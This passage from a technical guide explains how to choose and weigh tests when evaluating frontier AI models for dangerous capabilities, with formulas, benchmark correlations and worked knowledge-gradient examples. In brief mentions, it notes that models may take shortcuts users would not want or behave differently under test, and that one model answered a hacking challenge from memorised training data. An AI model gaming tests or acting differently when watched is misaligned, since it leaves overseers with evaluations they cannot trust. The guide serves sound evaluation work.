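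The choice of models also affects the results. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Across eight benchmarks, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 with a mean of 0.82. On a set of five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance among the 19 models with complete data. Krakauer cites Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found around 66% with 591 models.

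Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks:

| Release period | Models | Mean correlation | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period covers the rise of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor separates reasoning from breadth of recall in this period, but acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. Saturation is another possible cause. When most leading models score above 90% on a benchmark, their scores hardly differ, and a correlation calculated from such small differences is unreliable.

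### What remains to be learned about a new model

Epoch AI and Krakauer warn that release dates inflate these correlations. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 on almost any test, so any two benchmarks that cover both years will appear closely related. Suppose two capabilities share an average level that varies between generations of models with a variance of 4, and within a generation each varies independently around that average with a variance of 1. Their correlation is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 across all models, but zero among models of the same generation.

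An evaluator of a new model usually knows when it was released and how it did on standard benchmarks. What matters for the next test is how the questions are correlated *given* that information. The partial correlation measures this:

r_12·g = (r_12 − r_1g r_2g) / √((1 − r_1g²)(1 − r_2g²))

Here r_12 is the raw correlation between the two questions, and r_1g and r_2g are their correlations with the general score. If the raw correlation is 0.8 and each question has a correlation of 0.88 with the general score, the partial correlation is

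(0.8 − 0.7744) / (1 − 0.7744) = 0.0256 / 0.2256 ≈ 0.11

In the earlier example with a raw correlation of 0.8, each point by which an error-free autonomy result exceeded its forecast raised the cyber estimate by 0.8 points. Once the general score is known, each point raises the estimate by only about 0.11 points, and the standard deviation of each capability is about 4.7 instead of 10. The general score already contained most of what the autonomy test could have revealed about cyber capability. In the earlier release example, the autonomy test had no value for the cyber decision when the correlation was below roughly 0.22.

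The raw correlation between two questions doesn't determine how much correlation remains once g, the general level, is known. In the hierarchical prior with variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two questions in the same domain also have a correlation of 0.8. Knowing g removes 0.5 from both their covariance and their variances, which leaves a correlation of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This much remains because each question has a correlation of only 0.71 with g. Questions in different domains have no correlation left once g is known.

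The calculation is also sensitive to small errors. If the correlations with the general score were 0.85 instead of 0.88, the partial correlation would be 0.28, and if they were 0.90, it would be −0.05. A few dozen models are too few to distinguish these cases reliably.

A general score can also give a misleading answer if it already includes the benchmarks being compared. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. In the comparison of 15 benchmarks, the index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, all of which were inputs to it. Putting 0.90 and the median correlation of 0.73 into the formula gives −0.42. This is not good evidence of a real trade-off, because the medians come from different pairs and each benchmark helps determine the index. A fairer calculation would leave the two benchmarks out of the general score.

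Standard benchmarks don't reveal general capability perfectly either. If a tenth of the variance in the general level is still unknown, the correlation in the example is 0.34 rather than 0.11. With a factor model this adjustment is simple: the evaluator reduces the variance of the general factor to what remains and leaves the other factors as they are. If the evaluator has a covariance matrix but no factor model, the adjusted matrix for a known general score is

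Σ − cc'/v

where c lists the covariances of the questions with the general score and v is the variance of that score. The means must use the same information. An evaluator who has already raised the cyber forecast because of a strong general score, but still uses the raw covariance matrix, counts the general score once in the means and then overestimates what each new test will add.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

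The correlations so far all concern capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. Evaluators also ask about propensity, which is how often a model does something harmful without being asked. They also ask about safeguard strength, which is how much effort it takes to get harmful help from the model despite its refusals and filters.

A high correlation between coding and mathematics is no reason to expect either one to be correlated with propensity. Even the sign is unclear. More capable models may follow instructions more reliably, but they may also be better at finding shortcuts that their users would not want. The joint prior should therefore have separate parts for the different kinds of question. For capabilities C and propensities P, we can write

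Σ = [ Σ_C  K ; K'  Σ_P ]

where K contains the covariances between the two kinds. Setting K to zero is a reasonable start if there is no evidence about it, and the evaluator can then check whether modest positive or negative values would change the choice of test. Safeguards need a part of their own, and it may be better to group those questions by type of attack than by subject. Llewellyn and colleagues note that the authors of adversarial benchmarks often build the prompts in a category around the same vulnerability, so a model that resists one of these prompts will probably resist the others.

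Scores can mix these quantities. If a model refuses half the tasks in a cyber test, its score is low even if it could solve them all. Putting that score into the capability part of the prior would lower the estimates for every related capability, and underestimating them is the more dangerous error. The evaluator should record refusals separately or test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Capability results also last longer than safeguard results, because a filter that a developer adds in a week can make an old safeguard result irrelevant without changing the underlying capability.

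### Asking experts and checking the matrix

When earlier models have no comparable scores on a question, the evaluator has to ask experts. Experts probably find it easier to say how they would change a forecast than to judge a correlation directly. The evaluator can ask, "If the model scored 10 points higher than you expected on autonomy, how much would you raise your cyber estimate?" If the beliefs are normal, dividing the answer by 10 gives the slope ρs_c/s_a, where ρ is the correlation and s_c and s_a are the standard deviations for cyber and autonomy.

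The evaluator can check the answer by also asking the question in reverse, because the product of the two slopes is ρ². Suppose an expert would raise the cyber estimate by 6 points if the autonomy result were 10 points higher than expected, and would raise the autonomy estimate by 9 points in the reverse case. Then ρ² is 0.54 and ρ is about 0.73. These answers also imply that cyber has the smaller standard deviation, and the evaluator can ask whether the expert meant that. A product above 1 is impossible. The expert should see the model's general benchmark results before answering. Otherwise the answers will reflect the raw correlation, including everything those results already explain.

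Even when each correlation seems plausible, the whole set may be impossible. Suppose an expert gives a correlation of 0.9 between A and B, 0.9 between B and C, and 0.1 between A and C. If all three have a variance of 1, the variance of A − B + C is

3 + 2 × (−0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1) = −0.4

A variance can't be negative. If A and C are both that close to B, their own correlation must be at least 0.62.

A valid covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the questions has a negative variance. Equivalently, none of its eigenvalues is negative, which any statistics package can check. The hierarchical prior and the factor model always give a valid matrix. So does the Gaussian-process kernel above, provided d_ij is the straight-line distance between embeddings. The matrix may be invalid if someone enters correlations pair by pair or estimates each pair from a different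 set of models. Estimating from different sets is common in AI data because few models have results on every benchmark. In Krakauer's table of models and benchmarks, 58% of the entries are missing.

One repair is to shrink all the correlations towards zero until the matrix is valid. In the example, mixing in 19% of an identity matrix is enough, and changes the correlations to 0.73, 0.73 and 0.08. But an automatic repair may change the number the expert was most sure of, so it is better to show the expert the contradiction first and ask which answer to revise.

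When several experts disagree, the evaluator can average their covariance matrices, and the result will also be a valid covariance matrix. If their means differ too, the prior should be wider than that average, because it should also include the covariance of the means across experts. For example, if the experts who expect high cyber capability also expect high autonomy, their disagreement adds to the covariance between the two.

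### Estimates at several levels of aggregation

An evaluator may have a good idea of how the questions group together but none about the size of the covariances. Mes, Powell and Frazier (2009), in *Hierarchical Knowledge-Gradient for Sequential Sampling*, developed a version of the knowledge gradient for this case. It keeps an estimate at several levels of aggregation. For a cyber question, these could be the average result for the question itself, for all cyber questions and for all questions together. The overall estimate is a weighted average of them, with weights

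w_g = [1 / (v_g + δ_g²)] / Σ_h [1 / (v_h + δ_h²)]

Here v_g is the variance of the estimate at level g, and δ_g is its estimated bias, which is the difference between that estimate and the most detailed one available. Broad averages have low variance because they use more results, but they may be biased because they include other questions.

Suppose a single noisy test gives exploit writing a score of 60, with a variance of 100. The average for cyber questions is 50 with a variance of 25, and the average for all questions is 45 with a variance of 5. The squared biases are 0, 100 and 225. The weights are 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19, and the overall estimate is 53.5. If further tests leave the score at 60 and reduce its variance to 10, its weight rises to 0.89 and the overall estimate rises to 58.7. The estimate for a question without any results comes entirely from the broader levels.

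The knowledge gradient has the same form as before, with the new estimate for question i written as

a_i(x) + b_i(x)Z

The coefficient b_i(x) is a weighted sum over the levels that questions i and x share. A test of exploit writing therefore changes the estimates of other cyber questions through two levels and the estimates of biology questions through only one. The calculation also accounts for how the new result will make the shared averages more precise and change their weights. Mes and colleagues needed this step to prove that the method eventually finds the best alternative.

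In tests on 80 random functions, each with 128 alternatives, the hierarchical method consistently did better than random exploration and the knowledge gradient with independent beliefs, especially early on. When noise was low and there were many measurements, the independent version was sometimes slightly better at the end. A knowledge gradient that knew the true covariance did best, as expected. The paper is inconsistent about whether the hierarchical method comes closer to that version on smoother or on more jagged functions. In a transport problem with 2,725 alternatives, the hierarchical method found the best one in fewer than 1,200 measurements in all ten runs.

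AI evaluation has far fewer questions and tests than this. With a dozen results, the estimated biases are mostly noise, because each is the difference between two poorly known averages. The method also normally starts without prior information about the values, so it doesn't use what the evaluator already knows from earlier models. For 20 questions, an ordinary hierarchical prior with variances fitted to earlier models seems the better choice. The weighting scheme is more attractive for choosing among thousands of individual tasks or prompts, where writing down a covariance matrix would be impractical. *Sequential Learning with a Similarity Selection Index* (Zhou, Fu and Ryzhov, 2024) studies another selection problem that starts from prior information about how similar the alternatives are.

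### Learning the covariance

The methods so far either treat the covariance as known by the time testing starts or avoid specifying it. In *Ranking and Selection with Unknown Correlation Structures*, Qu, Ryzhov and Fu (2012) put a prior on the covariance as well as the means, and update it after every measurement. They use a normal-Wishart prior, a standard joint distribution for unknown means and an unknown covariance matrix. Its matrix B represents current beliefs about the covariances, and its number b increases with the amount of evidence.

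If every measurement covered all K alternatives at once, the posterior would have the same normal-Wishart form and the calculation would be easy. With one alternative measured at a time, it doesn't. Qu and colleagues therefore replace the true posterior after each measurement with the normal-Wishart distribution closest to it, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. When a test of alternative x gives the result y, the mean for alternative i changes by

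(y − μ_x) B_ix / (c B_xx)

where c depends on how much evidence there is already. This resembles the update for a known covariance, except that B takes its place and itself changes as results come in.

Uncertainty about the covariance also makes tests more valuable. The forecast for the next result follows a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, so a result surprising enough to change the decision is more likely. Qu and colleagues prove that the value of information falls as the degrees of freedom increase. In the limit, it equals the ordinary knowledge gradient.

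The researchers tested the method on finding the windiest of 64 locations, using data from four American regions. Each method had 100 measurements and started with a prior that pointed to the wrong area. The new method's loss from picking an inferior location was 27% to 97% lower than that of the correlated knowledge gradient, which treated the prior's covariances as correct. After only a few measurements, the correlated knowledge gradient chose worse than it would have with the prior alone. The researchers designed the experiment to favour a method that can correct its prior, but the new method also did better when they averaged over many priors. The later journal article, *Sequential Selection with Unknown Correlation Structures*, also reports better results than existing methods for known correlations.

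There are two obstacles to using this method for a single AI model. First, it uses the same matrix for correlations between true values and between simultaneous measurements. An evaluator who suspects that a lenient grader affects several scores needs to separate the two. Second, a new model has only one true level for each capability. Repeating its cyber and autonomy tests reduces uncertainty about both levels but still gives only one example of how the two capabilities vary together, so learning the correlation requires results from many models.

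The normal-Wishart prior works well across models, however. If an earlier model has results on every question, the evaluator can use the easy update for complete measurements. When the average levels are well established, the expected covariance after N models is

(n_0 Σ_0 + N S) / (n_0 + N)

where Σ_0 is the evaluator's first guess and S is the covariance observed around the average levels. This is shrinkage again, with α = n_0/(n_0 + N), but now the weight has a clear meaning: n_0 is the number of models that the first guess is worth. An evaluator who gives it the weight of 20 models and then sees complete results for ten would still put two-thirds of the weight on the guess. As developers change how they train models, older results should probably count for less than one model each.

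## Model the error of each evaluation

The evaluator needs a test's noise variance, λ, before running it to work out how far the result could move the estimates in the joint prior. Part of λ depends on the number of tasks. But a test can also be wrong in ways that extra tasks don't fix, because its tasks differ from the real risk or it shares a flaw with other tests.

### From a pass rate to an observation

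Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 cyber tasks. On the log-odds scale, its score is y = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. We can write the score as

y = θ + ε

where θ is the log-odds of the pass rate that the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar tasks, and ε is an error with mean zero and variance λ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies this by treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population.

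If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.046. Near a pass rate of p, a small change in the rate changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. The standard error on the log-odds scale is therefore

1/√(np(1 − p)) = 1/√21 ≈ 0.22

and λ is about 0.048. The noise variance of 0.25 in the earlier examples would correspond to only 19 such tasks.

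The evaluator doesn't know the pass rate in advance, so they have to compute λ from a forecast. With 100 tasks, λ is about 0.21 if the forecast is 5% and about 1 if it is 1%. A test that the model nearly always fails shows that the model's level is low, but gives little information about how low.

Running each task several times helps less than adding tasks. In an example where task difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller calculates that two answers per task reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four answers reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

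### Tasks that resemble each other

Tasks from the same source, such as ten variants of one template, tend to succeed or fail together. If each source supplies m tasks, and results from the same source have a correlation of r, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

Suppose the 100 cyber tasks consist of ten variants of each of ten templates, and r is 0.5. The factor is 5.5, so the standard error rises from 0.046 to 0.11 on the probability scale and from 0.22 to 0.51 on the log-odds scale. The 100 tasks then provide only as much information as 18 independent ones.

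Effects of this size occur in practice. On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on problems made from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose coding tasks come from 12 software repositories. Using 40 tasks from two repositories typically gave a standard deviation 1.25 times that of 40 random tasks.

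An evaluation with few sources can't show how much its sources differ, but results from earlier models can. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the results of three earlier submissions to predict the typical increase for other submissions with a median error of 1%, although r varied a lot between submissions. The prediction also had to account for how much of the benchmark each sample used. For example, if an evaluation draws eight of the ten available repositories, the choice of repositories adds little uncertainty.

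### Small samples and single tasks

The normal approximation is adequate when there are many independent tasks and the model passes some and fails some. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that with 100 tasks, the usual 95% intervals contained the true pass rate 92.5% of the time. That is probably good enough for ranking tests, though less so for reporting a result.

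The approximation breaks down when a model passes every task or none, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the log-odds are infinite. This is an ordinary outcome in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a model may well fail all 20 tasks. One alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend is a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. If every pass rate is equally likely beforehand, failing all 20 tasks gives a mean pass rate of 4.5% and leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is above 13%.

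However, separate beta distributions can't represent correlations between questions. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one beta distribution for each prompt and assumes that the prompts are independent, which keeps the calculation simple.

A version of the knowledge gradient for pass-or-fail results keeps the multivariate normal prior on the log-odds. Wang, Wang and Powell (2015), in *The Knowledge Gradient with Logistic Belief Models for Binary Classification*, developed it for problems such as choosing a medical treatment. The chance of passing a task on question x is σ(θ_x) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ_x)). After a pass or a fail, the exact posterior is no longer normal, so they find its most probable point and fit a normal distribution there. In the notation used here, the new means are

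θ̂ = μ + Σe_x(y − p̂), with p̂ = σ(θ̂_x)

where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Because p̂ depends on the answer, a computer has to solve the equation numerically. The vector Σe_x is the same as in the update for normal results, so a pass on one question still moves the others in proportion to their covariances. Each task adds p̂(1 − p̂) to the precision of θ_x, which is 1 divided by its variance. In the normal approximation, each task adds p(1 − p), so the two methods nearly agree when there are many tasks.

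There are only two possible results, so the knowledge gradient is

KG(x) = P(pass)V(pass) + P(fail)V(fail) − V(now)

where V is the value of the best decision under the beliefs in question. Suppose θ_x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A pass raises the mean to 0.40 and lowers the variance to 0.81. It also raises the mean of another question with the same variance and a correlation of 0.8 by 0.32. If a safeguard becomes worthwhile at an estimated log-odds of 0.5, a single task can't change the decision on question x and has no direct value. But seven passes in ten tasks would change it. An evaluator who plans to run ten tasks should therefore calculate the value of all ten together, averaging over every possible number of passes.

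Wang and colleagues compared their method with five other rules on artificial data and several public datasets. It usually found better alternatives, especially early on. The comparison favoured their method because they generated the results from the same logistic model that it uses, and because most of the other rules aim for accurate predictions everywhere rather than for the best alternative. Wang and colleagues also ignored correlations between the model's coefficients to save computation. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decision Making for Expensive Cost Functions* (Wang, Wang and Powell, 2017) gives update formulas for a full covariance matrix, using a slightly different S-shaped curve.

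### The gap between the tasks and the risk

Even an exact pass rate measures performance only on the tasks in the test, while the decision depends on something else, such as whether the model could break into a real network. Gekker and colleagues give several examples of this difference. Some developers run dangerous capability evaluations without internet access, which a real attacker would have, so the score may be too low. Leaked solutions can make it too high. In one hacking challenge, a model wrote out the correct contents of a file without opening it, evidently because it had seen the challenge in training. Other challenges in cyber competitions mainly test general computer science.

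The evaluator should therefore give the proxy, meaning the quantity that the test actually measures, its own entry in the joint prior:

θ_p = θ_r + δ

Here θ_r is the risk question, θ_p is the proxy and δ is the gap between them. If δ is independent of θ_r, the variance of θ_p is Var(θ_r) + Var(δ), and its covariance with θ_r is Var(θ_r). The payoffs depend only on θ_r, so a test of θ_p is valuable only because of this covariance.

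Suppose θ_r has a variance of 1 and δ has a variance of 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.82 between the proxy and the risk. A test of 100 tasks with λ = 0.048 reduces the variance of θ_r to 0.35. A test of 1,000 tasks would reduce it to 0.34, and no number of tasks can reduce it below a third. An evaluator who treated the proxy as the risk would report a variance of 0.046 after 100 tasks.

In *Multi-Information Source Optimization*, Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016) developed a knowledge gradient for information sources that each have an unknown bias. They put the biases and the true objective in one joint prior. They normally give each bias a prior mean of zero unless there is reason to expect it to go in a particular direction. There is often such a reason in AI evaluation, for example when the tasks are easier than a real attack.

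In one experiment by Poloczek and colleagues, the method set a company's stock levels using a fast, biased simulator and a slower one that they treated as accurate. It typically used only the fast simulator for the first 60 to 80 steps, then began to use the slower one. They think it used the fast simulator to get close to the best answer and switched because the remaining uncertainty was mostly about bias. *Extending Multi-Source Bayesian Optimization With Causality Principles* (2026) uses the same kind of model.

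Their method assumes that one source measures the truth without bias, but an evaluator can't let a model attack a real power grid to find out how far off the proxy was. The variance of δ therefore depends heavily on expert judgment, so it makes sense to try several values.

### Errors that several tests share

Several tests can also be wrong for the same reason, such as the lenient grader in the earlier example or weak elicitation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, for example with better prompts and tools. If it is weak, every score will be too low. A model that behaves differently under test also shifts its scores together. For test j, we can write

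y_j = θ + u + ε_j

where u is the same for every test and ε_j is new each time.

The 2009 method assumes independent errors. When evaluations share an error u, the evaluator can meet this assumption by adding u as another unknown to the state vector, the list of quantities in the joint prior. The remaining errors, ε_j, are then independent. Poloczek and colleagues use the same approach for groups of sources with a common flaw.

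Suppose θ has a variance of 1, and u and ε_j each have a variance of 0.25. The average of n tests has an error variance of 0.25 + 0.25/n, so the posterior variance of θ is

1 / (1 + 1/(0.25 + 0.25/n))

An analyst who treats both errors as independent noise gives every test an error variance of 0.5 and reports 1/(1 + n/0.5) instead.

| Number of tests | True posterior variance | Variance the analyst reports |
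|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.216 | 0.048 |
| No limit | 0.200 | 0 |

The mistake does no harm with one test but soon becomes serious as tests are added. Suppose the prior mean is at the danger threshold, and ten tests give an average score one unit below it. The true chance that the model is above the threshold is about 5%, but an analyst who makes the mistake would put it at less than one in 100,000.

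The ten tests let us estimate the sum θ + u quite precisely, but not how much of it is θ. Close agreement among the scores isn't evidence that u is small, because u shifts all of them equally. Similarly, Kher and colleagues point out that with random graders, the estimated pass rate describes the model and the grader together.

The formula for clustered tasks gives the same answer. The total errors of any two tests have a correlation of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so ten tests give as much information as 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8 independent ones, and no number of tests gives more information than two independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows more generally that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, so the value of adding another source can fall very quickly.

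### When to change the method

Suppose the estimate is exactly at the threshold for a safeguard after the ten tests, and the evaluator can afford one more measurement. The evaluator could repeat the test, or use a different method with the same total error variance, 0.5, but no error in common with the first ten. The evaluator could also audit the old method by measuring u directly, with a noise variance of 0.25. For the audit, experts could re-mark some of the answers if the grader is the suspected cause, or a specialist team could measure how much the score rises with better elicitation.

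| Next measurement | Knowledge gradient | Knowledge gradient if all errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Use a different method | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Audit the old method | 0.116 | 0 |

The different method is worth almost seven times as much as a repeat, but the analyst who ignores the shared error would rank them equally. The different method would still be better than a repeat with any error variance up to 33. The audit is worth the most because it changes how the evaluator should interpret all ten existing scores, even though it doesn't test the model's capability again.

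Gekker and colleagues recommend some overlap between different evaluations of the same capability, because the designers of each test make assumptions about how a model will approach a problem, and similar results from a different test provide some check on those assumptions.

Evaluation methods that look different may still share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models acting as graders was equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

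These figures are for individual items. Averaging over many tasks tends to cancel out errors in random directions, but not errors in the same direction. In the nine-grader study, 51% of the unanimous errors were items wrongly labeled "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of the items. For cyber tasks, a program that checks whether an exploit works is probably a better second method than another language model.

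If the tests share only some causes of error, the evaluator can give each cause its own entry in the state vector. Suppose elicitation accounts for 0.15 of the variance of u and the grader for 0.10. A new test that keeps the old elicitation but uses an independent, equally unreliable grader would have a knowledge gradient of 0.057, about half that of the completely different method.

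## Update the beliefs and compute the knowledge gradient

The evaluator now has the payoffs, a joint prior with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and a noise variance λ_x for each available test x. From these, the evaluator can calculate how a test result would change the estimates and how much those changes would improve the decision on average.

An invented example shows each step. A developer has three questions about a new model. Question A is its level in cyber operations, B is its ability to carry out long autonomous tasks, and C is its skill at AI research. Each has a separate safeguard that becomes worthwhile at 0. The prior means are 0, −0.4 and 0, so the evaluator would leave the autonomy safeguard off for now and has no preference either way about the other two. Every variance is 1. The correlation between cyber and autonomy is 0.8, as is the correlation between autonomy and AI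 research, and the correlation between cyber and AI research is 0.64. The covariance matrix is therefore

Σ = [ 1  0.8  0.64 ; 0.8  1  0.8 ; 0.64  0.8  1 ]

There is one test for each question. All three have a noise variance of 0.25 and cost the same.

### How one result moves every estimate

Test x gives the result y = θ_x + ε. Before the test, y has mean μ_x and variance λ_x + Σ_xx. The error ε is independent of the model's capabilities, so the covariance between y and any question θ_i is Σ_ix.

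Suppose the evaluator changes the estimate for question i by k_i for each unit by which the result exceeds its forecast. The error that remains after the change is

r_i = θ_i − μ_i − k_i(y − μ_x)

Its covariance with y is Σ_ix − k_i(λ_x + Σ_xx), which is zero if k_i = Σ_ix/(λ_x + Σ_xx). When quantities are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence. With this k_i, the result therefore contains no further information about the remaining error, and μ_i + k_i(y − μ_x) is the posterior mean. The posterior covariance of two questions is the covariance of their remaining errors. In matrix form, as Li and colleagues write the updates,

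μ_new = μ + Σe_x (y − μ_x)/(λ_x + Σ_xx)

Σ_new = Σ − Σe_x e_x'Σ/(λ_x + Σ_xx)

The vector Σe_x is column x of the covariance matrix, so each estimate moves in proportion to its covariance with the tested question.

The result y does not appear in the second formula, so before running a test, an evaluator can calculate how uncertain each estimate will be afterward. Reyes and Powell (2020) point out in *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* that in classical experimental design, the accuracy of a fitted linear model depends on the chosen experiments and not on their outcomes, so a scientist can choose the whole series in advance. The knowledge gradient also depends on the means, which change with the result, so the evaluator has to recompute it after every test.

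Because of this property, a result four standard deviations from its forecast reduces the variances exactly as much as a result that matches the forecast. The formulas take Σ and λ as given, even though such a surprise is a reason to doubt both.

Before the test, y is unknown, but its distance from the forecast in standard deviations,

Z = (y − μ_x)/√(λ_x + Σ_xx)

has a standard normal distribution. Substituting Z into the update gives

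μ_new = μ + σ̃(x)Z, where σ̃(x) = Σe_x/√(λ_x + Σ_xx)

We call σ̃(x) the update vector. The covariance update is Σ_new = Σ − σ̃(x)σ̃(x)', so the variance of question i falls by σ̃_i(x)², which is also the variance of its new mean. A test that does not reduce the uncertainty about a question therefore cannot change the estimate for that question.

In the example, the standard deviation of each forecast is √(0.25 + 1) = 1.118. Dividing the columns of Σ by this number gives the three update vectors:

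| Test | Change in cyber estimate | Change in autonomy estimate | Change in AI research estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.894 | 0.716 | 0.572 |
| Autonomy | 0.716 | 0.894 | 0.716 |
| AI research | 0.572 | 0.716 | 0.894 |

These are the changes when the result is one standard deviation above its forecast.

### Choosing the first test

The safeguards are separate, so each test's knowledge gradient is the sum of one term, |σ̃_i(x)| f(−|μ_i|/|σ̃_i(x)|), for each question i. The term for the tested question is the test's direct value, and the terms for the other questions add up to its spillover.

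For the autonomy test, the direct term has a mean 0.4 below the threshold and an update of 0.894. The ratio is 0.4/0.894 = 0.447, f(−0.447) is 0.2146, and the term is 0.894 × 0.2146 = 0.192. The cyber estimate is exactly at its threshold, so its term is 0.716 × f(0) = 0.716 × 0.399 = 0.285. The AI research term is also 0.285. The total of the three terms is 0.763.

For the cyber test, the direct term is 0.894 × 0.399 = 0.357. The autonomy term has a ratio of 0.4/0.716 = 0.559, so it is 0.716 × 0.1802 = 0.129. The AI research term is 0.572 × 0.399 = 0.228. The total is 0.714, and the AI research test has the same total by symmetry.

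| Test | Direct value | Spillover | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.714 |
| Autonomy | 0.192 | 0.571 | 0.763 |
| AI research | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.714 |

The autonomy test should go first, although its direct value is just over half that of the others. An evaluator who treated the questions as independent would compare only the direct values and run it last. It ranks first because autonomy is strongly correlated with both cyber and AI research, which are less correlated with each other. Their correlation of 0.64 is the product of their correlations with autonomy (0.8 × 0.8), so if the evaluator knew the autonomy level exactly, learning about one would reveal nothing about the other.

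Expected improvement, the most common rule in Bayesian optimisation, would miss this kind of value. As Frazier explains in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), it depends only on the posterior at the point sampled, while the knowledge gradient accounts for how the sample changes the posterior everywhere. A measurement can therefore be valuable even if the point it tests turns out to be poor.

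The evaluator can also write down in advance which safeguards each autonomy result would lead to. The cyber and AI research estimates become positive if the autonomy result is above −0.4, its forecast. The autonomy estimate becomes positive only if the result is above 0.1, because each unit of surprise raises that estimate by 1/1.25 = 0.8 and it has to rise by 0.4. The plan is therefore to impose no safeguards if the result is below −0.4, the cyber and AI research safeguards if it is between −0.4 and 0.1, and all three if it is above 0.1. The evaluator gives these outcomes probabilities of 50%, 17% and 33%.

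In the middle case, an autonomy result of 0 would trigger the cyber safeguard but not the autonomy safeguard because of the prior. The evaluator started out indifferent about the cyber safeguard, so any higher-than-expected autonomy result is enough to justify it. The autonomy estimate started well below its threshold, and a result of 0 would not raise it that far.

### After the first result

Suppose the autonomy test returns 0.6. This is 1.0 above the forecast of −0.4, or Z = 1.0/1.118 = 0.894 standard deviations. The new means are

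- cyber: 0 + 0.716 × 0.894 = 0.64
- autonomy: −0.4 + 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.40
- AI research: 0 + 0.716 × 0.894 = 0.64

The variance is now 1 − 0.716² = 0.488 for cyber and AI research, and 1 − 0.894² = 0.200 for autonomy. The covariance between autonomy and either of the others falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.716 × 0.894 = 0.160. The covariance between cyber and AI research falls from 0.64 to 0.64 − 0.716² = 0.128. The new matrix is

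Σ_new = [ 0.488  0.160  0.128 ; 0.160  0.200  0.160 ; 0.128  0.160  0.488 ]

The correlations are now 0.51 between autonomy and the other two questions, and 0.26 between cyber and AI research. Much of what the three questions had in common is now known, so the next test will have less spillover.

All three means are now positive, so the evaluator would impose all three safeguards, with an expected payoff of 0.64 + 0.40 + 0.64 = 1.68. The best expected payoff before the test was 0, so the gain from this result is 1.68. That is more than the knowledge gradient of 0.763, which averages over all possible results, including the half of cases in which the evaluator imposes nothing and gains nothing.

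To choose the second test, the evaluator repeats the calculation with the new means and matrix. For the cyber test, the standard deviation of the forecast is √(0.25 + 0.488) = 0.859, and the update vector is (0.488, 0.160, 0.128)/0.859 = (0.568, 0.186, 0.149). For the autonomy test, the standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.200) = 0.671, and the update vector is (0.160, 0.200, 0.160)/0.671 = (0.239, 0.298, 0.239).

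| Next test | From the cyber decision | From the autonomy decision | From the AI research decision | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.0370 | 0.0011 | 0.0000 | 0.038 |
| Autonomy | 0.0003 | 0.0124 | 0.0003 | 0.013 |
| AI research | 0.0000 | 0.0011 | 0.0370 | 0.038 |

The cyber and AI research tests now tie for first, and repeating the autonomy test comes last. Almost all of the remaining value is direct. The evaluator can choose whichever of the tied tests is more convenient.

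The values are much lower than in the first round, partly because the evaluator is less uncertain and partly because the estimates have moved away from their thresholds. If the autonomy result had matched its forecast of −0.4, the covariance matrix would be the same, but the means would still be 0, −0.4 and 0. The knowledge gradient of the cyber test would then be 0.287. So the lower uncertainty reduces it from 0.714 to 0.287, and the change in the means reduces it further to 0.038.

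The evaluator only needs to keep μ and Σ for later rounds, because under the normal model they summarise all earlier results. The order of those results doesn't affect the posterior. Reyes and Powell call everything known after n experiments the "state", and they include the physical condition of the laboratory, such as whether a machine is already set up for a particular catalyst. An AI evaluator might similarly record which test environments already work, since that affects what the next test costs.

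Choosing one test at a time is also different from ordering two together: the best pair in this example leaves out the autonomy test.

### When the actions compete

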